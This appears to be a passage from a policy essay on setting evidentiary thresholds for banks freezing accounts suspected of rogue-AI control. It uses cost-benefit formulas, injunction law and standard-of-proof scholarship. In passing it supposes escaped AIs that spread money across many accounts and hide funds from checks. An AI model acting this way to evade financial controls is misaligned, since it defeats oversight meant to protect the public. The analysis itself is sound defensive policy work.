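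A public fund could fill this gap. If a government freezes innocent people's accounts to protect everyone else from a rogue AI, taxpayers have good reason to share the cost. The filter in the earlier example flagged about 100,000 legitimate accounts. If a bank froze them all, paying each customer $500 would cost about $50 million. The furniture maker would lose far more than $500, so the fund could follow the model of Bank of America's redress, paying a lump sum first and then more to people who can prove a bigger loss. It would also have to watch for customers who made their accounts look automated to collect the $500.

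## Where to set the evidentiary threshold

A three-day freeze harms the furniture maker far less than a thirty-day one, so it should require less evidence. How much less depends on the harm a rogue AI could do with the money if the bank didn't freeze it. A formula compares that harm with the harm of the freeze. The examples below use assumed probabilities and dollar figures, because nobody has measured the damage such an AI would do or how often one controls an account.

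### The formula

A bank deciding whether to freeze an account would need four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that a rogue AI controls the account
- *L*, the loss if a rogue AI controls the account and keeps the money
- *e*, the share of that loss that a freeze would avert
- *C*, the cost of the freeze if no rogue AI controls the account

If a rogue AI does control the account, the freeze averts a loss of e × L. If not, it costs C. On average, the freeze does more good than harm if:

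p × e × L > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the smallest probability that justifies a freeze:

p > C / (C + e × L)

The right-hand side is the evidentiary threshold. It falls when failing to freeze AI-controlled funds would do more damage or when a freeze would prevent more of that damage, and it rises when a mistaken freeze would do more harm.

When little is at stake, the threshold can be very high. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. Suppose his bank could have prevented the purchase only by holding his account for three days, at a cost to him of $500. To justify the hold, the bank would have needed to be 94% sure that the agent had overstepped.

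High stakes alone don't justify requiring stronger evidence. In *Burden of Proof*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (2012) points out that multiplying the harm from acting wrongly and the harm from failing to act by the same factor doesn't change the balance between them. If a company is ten times the size of the furniture maker, a wrongful freeze might cost it ten times as much, but a rogue AI with its money might also do ten times the damage. Kaplow compares the problem to medicine, where doctors give a cheap, safe treatment on a small chance that it will help but want to be nearly certain before giving a dangerous one.

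### The same calculation in court

Judges face a similar choice when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains the defendant before the trial. The legal scholar John Leubsdorf analysed these orders in 1978. The appeals judge Richard Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, later put the reasoning into symbols. A judge should grant the injunction only if:

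P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

Here P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H<sub>p</sub> is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and H<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Substituting e × L for H<sub>p</sub> and C for H<sub>d</sub> gives the formula for a freeze.

Posner counts only irreparable harm, meaning harm that a court can't put right later. In the case he was deciding, a manufacturer of surgical staplers had tried to drop its distributor. The distributor's losses were irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and probably couldn't pay damages after the trial. Recovering damages from a rogue AI would be even harder, since nobody could sue it, so nearly all the harm it did would count.

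The distributor had also posted a $5 million bond to compensate the manufacturer if the injunction proved wrongful. The bond reduced the potential harm to the manufacturer, though Posner recognised that the money might come too late to save it. Likewise, a promise to repay the furniture maker reduces C much more if the money arrives before payday.

Posner didn't present the formula as a new legal standard, and he accepted that judges usually can't put numbers on its terms. Some judges still disliked it. In a separate opinion in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called it "intellectually diverting" and noted complaints that it left trial judges with almost none of their usual discretion. The lack of numbers is a bigger problem for a bank employee with one suspicious account and an hour to decide than for a legislator, who can make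 one estimate of C for all three-day holds on small businesses, which others can then dispute.

### A three-day hold and a thirty-day freeze

The filter in the earlier example flagged 99 rogue accounts and about 100,000 legitimate ones, a precision of about 0.1%. Suppose each rogue account would cause a $1 million loss and a freeze would avert half of it. Suppose also that a three-day hold costs an innocent customer $500 on average and a thirty-day freeze costs $20,000.

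| Measure | Checks the account has failed | Probability that it is rogue | Threshold if L = $1 million | Threshold if L = $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day hold | One | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Thirty-day freeze | One | 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Thirty-day freeze | Two, independent | 8.9% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

If each rogue account would cause $1 million in losses, the three-day hold roughly breaks even. Holding every flagged account would avert $49.5 million in losses and cost innocent customers $50 million. If each rogue account would cause $10 million in losses, the hold is clearly worthwhile, because it averts ten times as much for the same cost.

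A thirty-day freeze on the same evidence fails at either assumed loss per rogue account. At $1 million per account, it would avert the same $49.5 million in losses but cost innocent customers about $2 billion. The longer freeze would pass if the bank froze only the accounts that also failed a second independent check of the same quality. Freezing those accounts, about 98 rogue and 1,000 legitimate, would avert $49 million in losses and cost innocent customers $20 million.

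This suggests holding accounts briefly on weak evidence and requiring much stronger evidence to keep the money frozen. But the same averted loss can't be counted for both the hold and the freeze. If a rogue AI gets its money back after three days, the hold may only have allowed time for the second check. As a single plan, holding all the flagged accounts and then freezing those that fail the second check would cost innocent customers about $70 million and avert $49 million in losses. The plan would break even only if each rogue account caused a loss of about $1.4 million.

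The bank could do better by making the second check before it holds any funds. Suppose each check takes an employee half an hour and costs $25. Checking all the flagged accounts would cost about $2.5 million, and the bank would then freeze only the 1,100 or so that failed. The total cost would fall from more than $70 million to about $22.5 million. This plan would still cost slightly less even if half of the rogue AIs moved their money during the checks. If the flags arrived evenly over a year, about 25 full-time employees could handle them. If they all arrived in one night, the bank would have to choose between holding accounts before checking them and leaving them open until it could.

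### Whether the evidence should always rise with time

Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, finds that the question of whether later stages should require stronger evidence is "far more complicated than is generally appreciated". Legal cases also pass through stages, from an investigation to a motion to dismiss and then a trial. One reason to demand more evidence later is that the authorities already know more by then, so they gain less from further inquiry. Kaplow finds that this reasoning works best when a system begins with the checks that provide the most information for their cost, such as the half-hour review.

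However, costs already incurred can justify continuing a freeze on weaker evidence. Suppose the furniture maker's account has been frozen for 27 days. Her staff have left and her website is down, so another three days might cost her only $300. If the bank applied the formula again at that point, the threshold would be about 0.06%, lower than for the first three days. The calculation would be correct, but a bank allowed to reason this way would have less and less reason to hurry. A sensible rule would therefore base the required evidence on the total length of the freeze, not on the cost of the next few days.

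Brooks (2023), in the *Washington University Law Review*, argues that courts shouldn't weigh these harms at a preliminary stage, at least when they couldn't consider them after a full hearing. Otherwise, he says, the law governing a dispute would change from month to month with the court's calendar. If the law ultimately allowed a freeze only when a rogue AI actually controlled the money, he would presumably object to a judge freezing an account for three days just because the possible loss was large. Legislators could meet much of this objection by writing the short hold, and the evidence it requires, into the law.

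### When the second check repeats the first

A flag is useful because the filter is 99 times as likely to flag a rogue account as a legitimate one. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account is rogue by this number, called the likelihood ratio, so two flags raise the odds from about 1:100,000 to about 1:10. Doctors often use such ratios, but Kaplow (2024) says legal scholars have given them only modest attention.

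That works only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the second check also flags half of the legitimate accounts that the first one flagged. The bank would be left with 98 rogue accounts and 50,000 legitimate ones. Only 0.2% of the flagged accounts would be rogue, far too few for a thirty-day freeze to pass at the $1 million loss. For the freeze to pass, the second check could repeat no more than about 2.5% of the first one's mistakes.

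Banks may struggle to get an independent second opinion. The economist Jon Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects most institutions to run the same few AI models. If so, two banks that both found an account suspicious might in effect have run the same model twice. Phoning the owner or the agent's developer would avoid that problem.

### When the possible loss is a catastrophe

If each rogue account would instead cause a loss of $1 trillion, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold for a thirty-day freeze falls to 1 in 25 million. When the bank knows only that an AI agent uses an account, the chance that the account is rogue is 1 in 100,000, far above the threshold. Even an account that the filter has cleared has a chance of about 1 in 10 million, which is also above the threshold. The bank should therefore freeze all 10 million accounts for thirty days, at a cost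 of about $200 billion.

Supporters of freezing early could accept this result. For each account that the filter had cleared, the freeze would cost $20,000 and avert an expected loss of about $50,000. People reason the same way when they insure a house against a fire that will almost certainly never happen. Kaplow also accepts that when an authority regulates future conduct, the threshold should be very low if the harm would be great. In his example, an examiner should be more certain that a driver is safe before licensing her to carry hazardous materials than before giving her an ordinary licence.

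But an examiner has seen lorry crashes, and nobody has seen the loss that the bank is trying to prevent. Someone who thinks L is $1 million and someone who thinks it is $1 trillion will set thresholds that differ by a factor of about a million. An official who wanted to freeze an account could nearly always justify it by assuming a large enough loss. Kaplow argues that a high threshold can be especially valuable where a government might use the law against its opponents. Such a government could easily abuse a rule that depends on a number nobody can check.

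The same reasoning would apply to people who don't use AI. There is a tiny chance that any given bank customer is planning a biological attack. If a large enough possible loss justified freezing an account on almost no evidence, banks could freeze everyone's money.

An average loss of $1 trillion per rogue account is also hard to believe. At that rate, a hundred rogue accounts would cause losses of $100 trillion, nearly a year's output of the world economy. Many escaped AIs might run out of money. If one rogue account in a million led to a $10 trillion disaster and the rest did no harm, the average loss would be $10 million. A three-day hold after one flag would still be worthwhile, but a thirty-day freeze wouldn't.

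Freezing one account might also do little to prevent a catastrophe, because an AI capable of causing one might have money in fifty places. For a $1 billion loss, the threshold is 0.004% if a thirty-day freeze would avert half the loss, but about 2% if it would avert only a thousandth. Kaplow's basic model assumes that a prohibition works perfectly and costs nothing to enforce, which he says is often unrealistic. It would be especially unrealistic here, because the most dangerous AIs would probably be the best at hiding their money. As the potential loss rises, the share of it that a freeze would avert may fall, so the threshold might fall much less than the trillion-dollar example suggests.

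The formula also considers one account at a time, although frozen accounts affect each other. If the furniture maker can't pay her timber merchant, he may be unable to pay his driver. Posner would count such harm to third parties on the defendant's side. Suppose each hold also costs other people $1,000. At a loss of $1 million per rogue account, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the hold no longer comes close to breaking even. The extra cost per hold would probably grow with the number of holds, because suppliers who could cope with one late payment might not cope with thirty. Danielsson similarly notes that a shock the financial system could manage on a calm day can spread during a crisis.

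In practice, a bank could hold only as many accounts as its employees can review within three days, starting with the most suspicious. It wouldn't need to know L, so a guess that L is a trillion dollars could no longer lead it to freeze every account. The bank might, however, leave a dangerous account free to move its money.

### Why a ratio of mistakes is not a threshold

Deciding how many wrongful freezes are acceptable for each miss may seem a simpler way to set the threshold. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many people have taken this to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% sure, since 10/11 is about 91%.

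DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that a 91% standard of proof could lead to any ratio of mistakes, including one in which courts convict more innocent people than they let guilty people go. The ratio also depends on how well jurors can tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty.

The same problem arises with freezes. If each rogue account would cause a loss of $10 million, the threshold for a three-day hold is 0.01%, and the bank should hold every account the filter flags. In the original example, the bank would make about 100,000 wrongful holds for each miss. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of legitimate accounts instead of 1%, there would be about 10,000 for each miss. If the rate stayed at 1% but there were 10,000 rogue accounts instead of 100, there would be about 1,000. The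 threshold is the same in all three cases, so a bank told to make no more than 100 wrongful holds per miss couldn't work out from that limit alone how sure it should be before holding an account.

A ratio can be more useful when it compares how bad the two kinds of mistake are. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi treat judges' versions of Blackstone's ratio as estimates and use them to calculate a standard of proof. If a wrongful freeze were ten times as bad as a miss, the calculation would give a threshold of 91%. But someone would have to defend that comparison, and few people would make it when the miss involves a rogue AI.

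*The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) instead suggests comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with her risk of becoming the victim of someone wrongly acquitted. In the example with a loss of $1 million, each innocent customer has a 1% chance of a $500 hold, an expected cost of $5. If the 10 million customers shared the rogue AIs' damage equally, the holds would save each of them about $4.95. A customer can judge this choice more easily than a threshold of 0.1%. The comparison also raises the question of who bears each risk. If the holds fell mainly on small firms and the damage on everyone, the average would hide that small firms lost more than they gained.

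### How a threshold changes behaviour beforehand

The evidentiary threshold determines which accounts a bank freezes, but Kaplow stresses that a threshold also changes what people do before anyone suspects them. A low threshold can deter harmful acts, but it can also discourage harmless ones, an effect he calls chilling.

Suppose AI agents save 10 million customers $100 each a year, and fear of a freeze leads 5% of the customers to stop using them. Those customers would lose a total of $50 million a year, as much as all the three-day holds in the example cost. The formula leaves out this loss unless C includes it.

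Changes in behaviour can also make a filter look better or worse than it is. If half of the honest customers gave up their agents, the filter would flag about 50,000 legitimate accounts instead of 100,000, and its precision would double to 0.2%. An official might think the filter had improved when it had only driven honest users away. Kaplow also describes the opposite effect, where a higher threshold can encourage so much more harmless activity that the number of mistakes rises.

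Research on law enforcement suggests that wrongful penalties also give people less reason to obey. Suppose a bank freezes 5% of unregistered agents' accounts each year and 1% of registered ones', and a freeze costs the owner $20,000. Registering then saves an owner $800 a year on average. If the bank begins wrongly freezing 4% of registered agents' accounts, registering saves only $200, and an owner who would have to spend $300 to register may not bother. The saving would also fall to $200 if the bank instead froze only 2% of unregistered agents' accounts. In the standard economic model, wrongful penalties and missed offenders weaken deterrence equally.

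Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) argue in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* that wrongful penalties do more damage if people dislike risk, feel losses more strongly than gains, or particularly mind being punished for something they didn't do. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) add that punishment is costly, so a wrongful conviction costs society more than a wrongful acquittal even if both weaken deterrence equally. A wrongful freeze has a similar extra cost, because the owner loses the use of her money.

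Scholars disagree about whether wrongful penalties weaken deterrence. According to an earlier version of *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Lando argued in 2006 that mistaking one person for another doesn't reduce deterrence, because a person runs that risk whether or not she commits a crime. Similarly, a customer whose agent pays bills at 4 a.m. might face the same risk of a freeze whether or not she registered the agent. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* that wrongful convictions generally do reduce deterrence. In either case, a bank that wants customers to register their agents should make registration lower the risk of a freeze.

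All this applies mainly to people, and to any AI that could choose to register and obey the law.

### What each position has to assume

The three positions can be read as different claims about the terms of the formula.

| Position | *p*, the probability of rogue control | *e*, the share of the loss a freeze averts | *L*, the loss from a miss | *C*, the cost of a wrongful freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
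| Freeze early | Low, but a flag raises it well above a guess | Large, because the AI needs the money and can't easily get it elsewhere | Very large | Small, because the freeze is short and someone corrects mistakes quickly |
| Require proof first | Unreliable until a court has tested the evidence | Small against a capable AI | Modest, or too uncertain to justify action | Large, including harm to third parties and chilling |
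| Identify and limit agents | Much clearer once the principal answers | Nearly as large for a cap as for a full freeze | Smaller, because the agent can spend less | Very small |

Denton's proposal depends on a large e and a small C, and it is weakest where crypto is involved. If an AI could pay for everything it needed without using an exchange or a stablecoin that the issuer could freeze, e would be close to zero, and even a very large L might not justify freezing the AI's bank account.

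People who require proof before a freeze have to explain why the threshold should be so high. With the costs in the example, a 50% threshold for a thirty-day freeze would be right only if a rogue account would cause a loss of $40,000. Few people who worry about rogue AI would accept such a low figure. Supporters of proof would therefore do better to argue that banks and officials will overestimate p, or misuse a power that depends on guesses. Kaplow suspects that a 50% standard appeals to people in civil cases largely because 50 is the only obvious number between 0 and 100.

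Supporters of identification and limits have to show that a milder measure prevents most of the loss that a freeze would prevent. Suppose a temporary spending cap costs an innocent customer $20 and averts 40% of the loss, while a three-day hold costs $500 and averts 50%. At a loss of $1 million, the cap is easily justified for any account that the filter flags. The hold would avert only another 10% of the loss and cost another $480, so the bank would need to be about 0.5% sure before choosing it over the cap, compared with 0.1% if the only alternative were to do nothing.

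If the potential loss is $1 billion, however, that extra 10% would justify the hold at a probability of only about 1 in 200,000. Supporters of limits who accept that a rogue AI could do that much damage can't rely only on the low cost of limits. They also have to show that a full freeze would add almost no protection, perhaps because an AI that noticed the cap would already have moved its other money.
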